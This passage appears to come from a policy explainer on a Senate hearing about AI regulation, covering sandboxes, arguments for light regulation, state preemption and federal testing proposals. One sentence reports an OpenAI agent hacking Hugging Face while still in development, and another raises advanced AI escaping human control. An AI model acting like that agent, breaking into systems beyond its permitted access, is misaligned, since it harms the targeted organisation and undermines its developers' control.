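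Cruz said a sandbox was "not a free pass" because conduct that is illegal without AI would stay illegal with it. That holds for laws the waiver doesn't cover, such as those against fraud. But a waiver lets someone do what a regulation would otherwise forbid, so its safety depends on which regulations the government waives. Kratsios gave a good example of careful use, a drone pilot program that had produced the data regulators needed to write a new rule for flights beyond the operator's sight.

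Cantwell returned to the stalled committee bills she had complained about in May. They covered several of the Action Plan's recommendations, including NIST standards, shared computing resources for researchers and AI education. "Unfortunately, they got held up," she said. She and Senator Todd Young of Indiana planned to reintroduce their bill to establish NIST's AI center in law. In her written questions, Cantwell asked Kratsios to support establishing the center in law, but he promised only to work with her on legislation.

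### Does light regulation help the United States win?

Cruz, Altman and Kratsios made slightly different versions of the same argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The United States will lead in AI only if its companies build and spread their products quickly.
2. Making companies get government approval before they release a product would slow them down.
3. Different laws in different states would slow them down further.
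4. So Congress should avoid prior approval and override most state AI laws.

Smith gave the best support for the first premise. He said that 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China, and that whoever reaches them first will be hard to replace, as happened with the Chinese company Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Cruz relied more on history, saying that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. But he credited this to both technology and shale oil and gas, and the two economies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much regulation mattered.

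Leadership also requires more than speed. Smith wrote that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the more basic criticism that the hearing barely touched on catastrophic risk. The record mostly supports this. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana joked about Skynet, and Fetterman asked about the "singularity," the idea that AI could start improving itself. Altman answered that people should approach the technology "with humility and some caution," and nobody asked what that would involve. If advanced AI could escape human control, as many researchers fear, the country that built it first would not necessarily benefit.

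The second premise is true, since any approval process takes time. But Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. Congress has many milder options, such as liability for harm, mandatory testing and labels on AI-generated content, and the argument against prior approval doesn't apply to them. Even the European Union's AI Act lets most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Cruz also said that a California safety bill, SB 1047, had been "overwhelmingly defeated," but both houses of the legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

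Approval before release might also come too late for some dangers. In 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing and testing the agent. Rules to prevent such cases would have to cover what companies do inside their own labs, a subject no senator raised with the four executives.

The third premise is strongest for small companies and for builders of data centers. Intrator said a company could make an enormous investment and then find it "trapped" in a state whose rules prevented its full use. Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. But companies don't always make a separate product for each set of rules. Smith said most American companies of any size follow European privacy law across the United States because that is more efficient. He concluded from this that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing."

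The longest delays that the witnesses put numbers on came from construction permits, not AI laws, and the slowest permit Smith named was a federal one. Congress could speed up those permits without overriding any state's AI law.

### Preemption and the states

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more but can't let them pay less. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a law on commercial email, works more like a ceiling. California had passed a law requiring senders to get consent first, but the weaker federal law displaced it before it could take effect.

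Companies that want one set of rules need a federal ceiling, because a floor lets states keep adding requirements. Consumer advocates usually prefer a floor, since states can then respond to new harms while Congress is deadlocked. Blackburn made a similar point to Kratsios about artists' rights, saying states had acted because Congress had "proven incapable" of protecting creative work.

In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where his version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year compromise, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the ban from the bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz voted with the majority.

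Some of the 99 senators in the majority, like Cruz, still wanted preemption and voted for a measure that was going to pass anyway. But the vote showed that a ban without federal protections had very little support. Cruz included preemption in the legislative framework he released ten weeks later, this time alongside measures against AI-enabled fraud.

In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. It told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome, which at least partly answered Peters's question about who would decide. The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the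 administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

In October 2026 Cantwell proposed a framework that includes federal testing of AI. Testing would depend on the kind of measurement that Greg Brockman had asked the government to support in 2016. Kratsios had told senators that the science of such measurement was "certainly not advanced enough" and that it would be his top priority for NIST. If the government only published test results, companies could still release systems that failed. If a failed test could block a release, it would be the kind of prior approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025, and close to what he had recommended in 2023.
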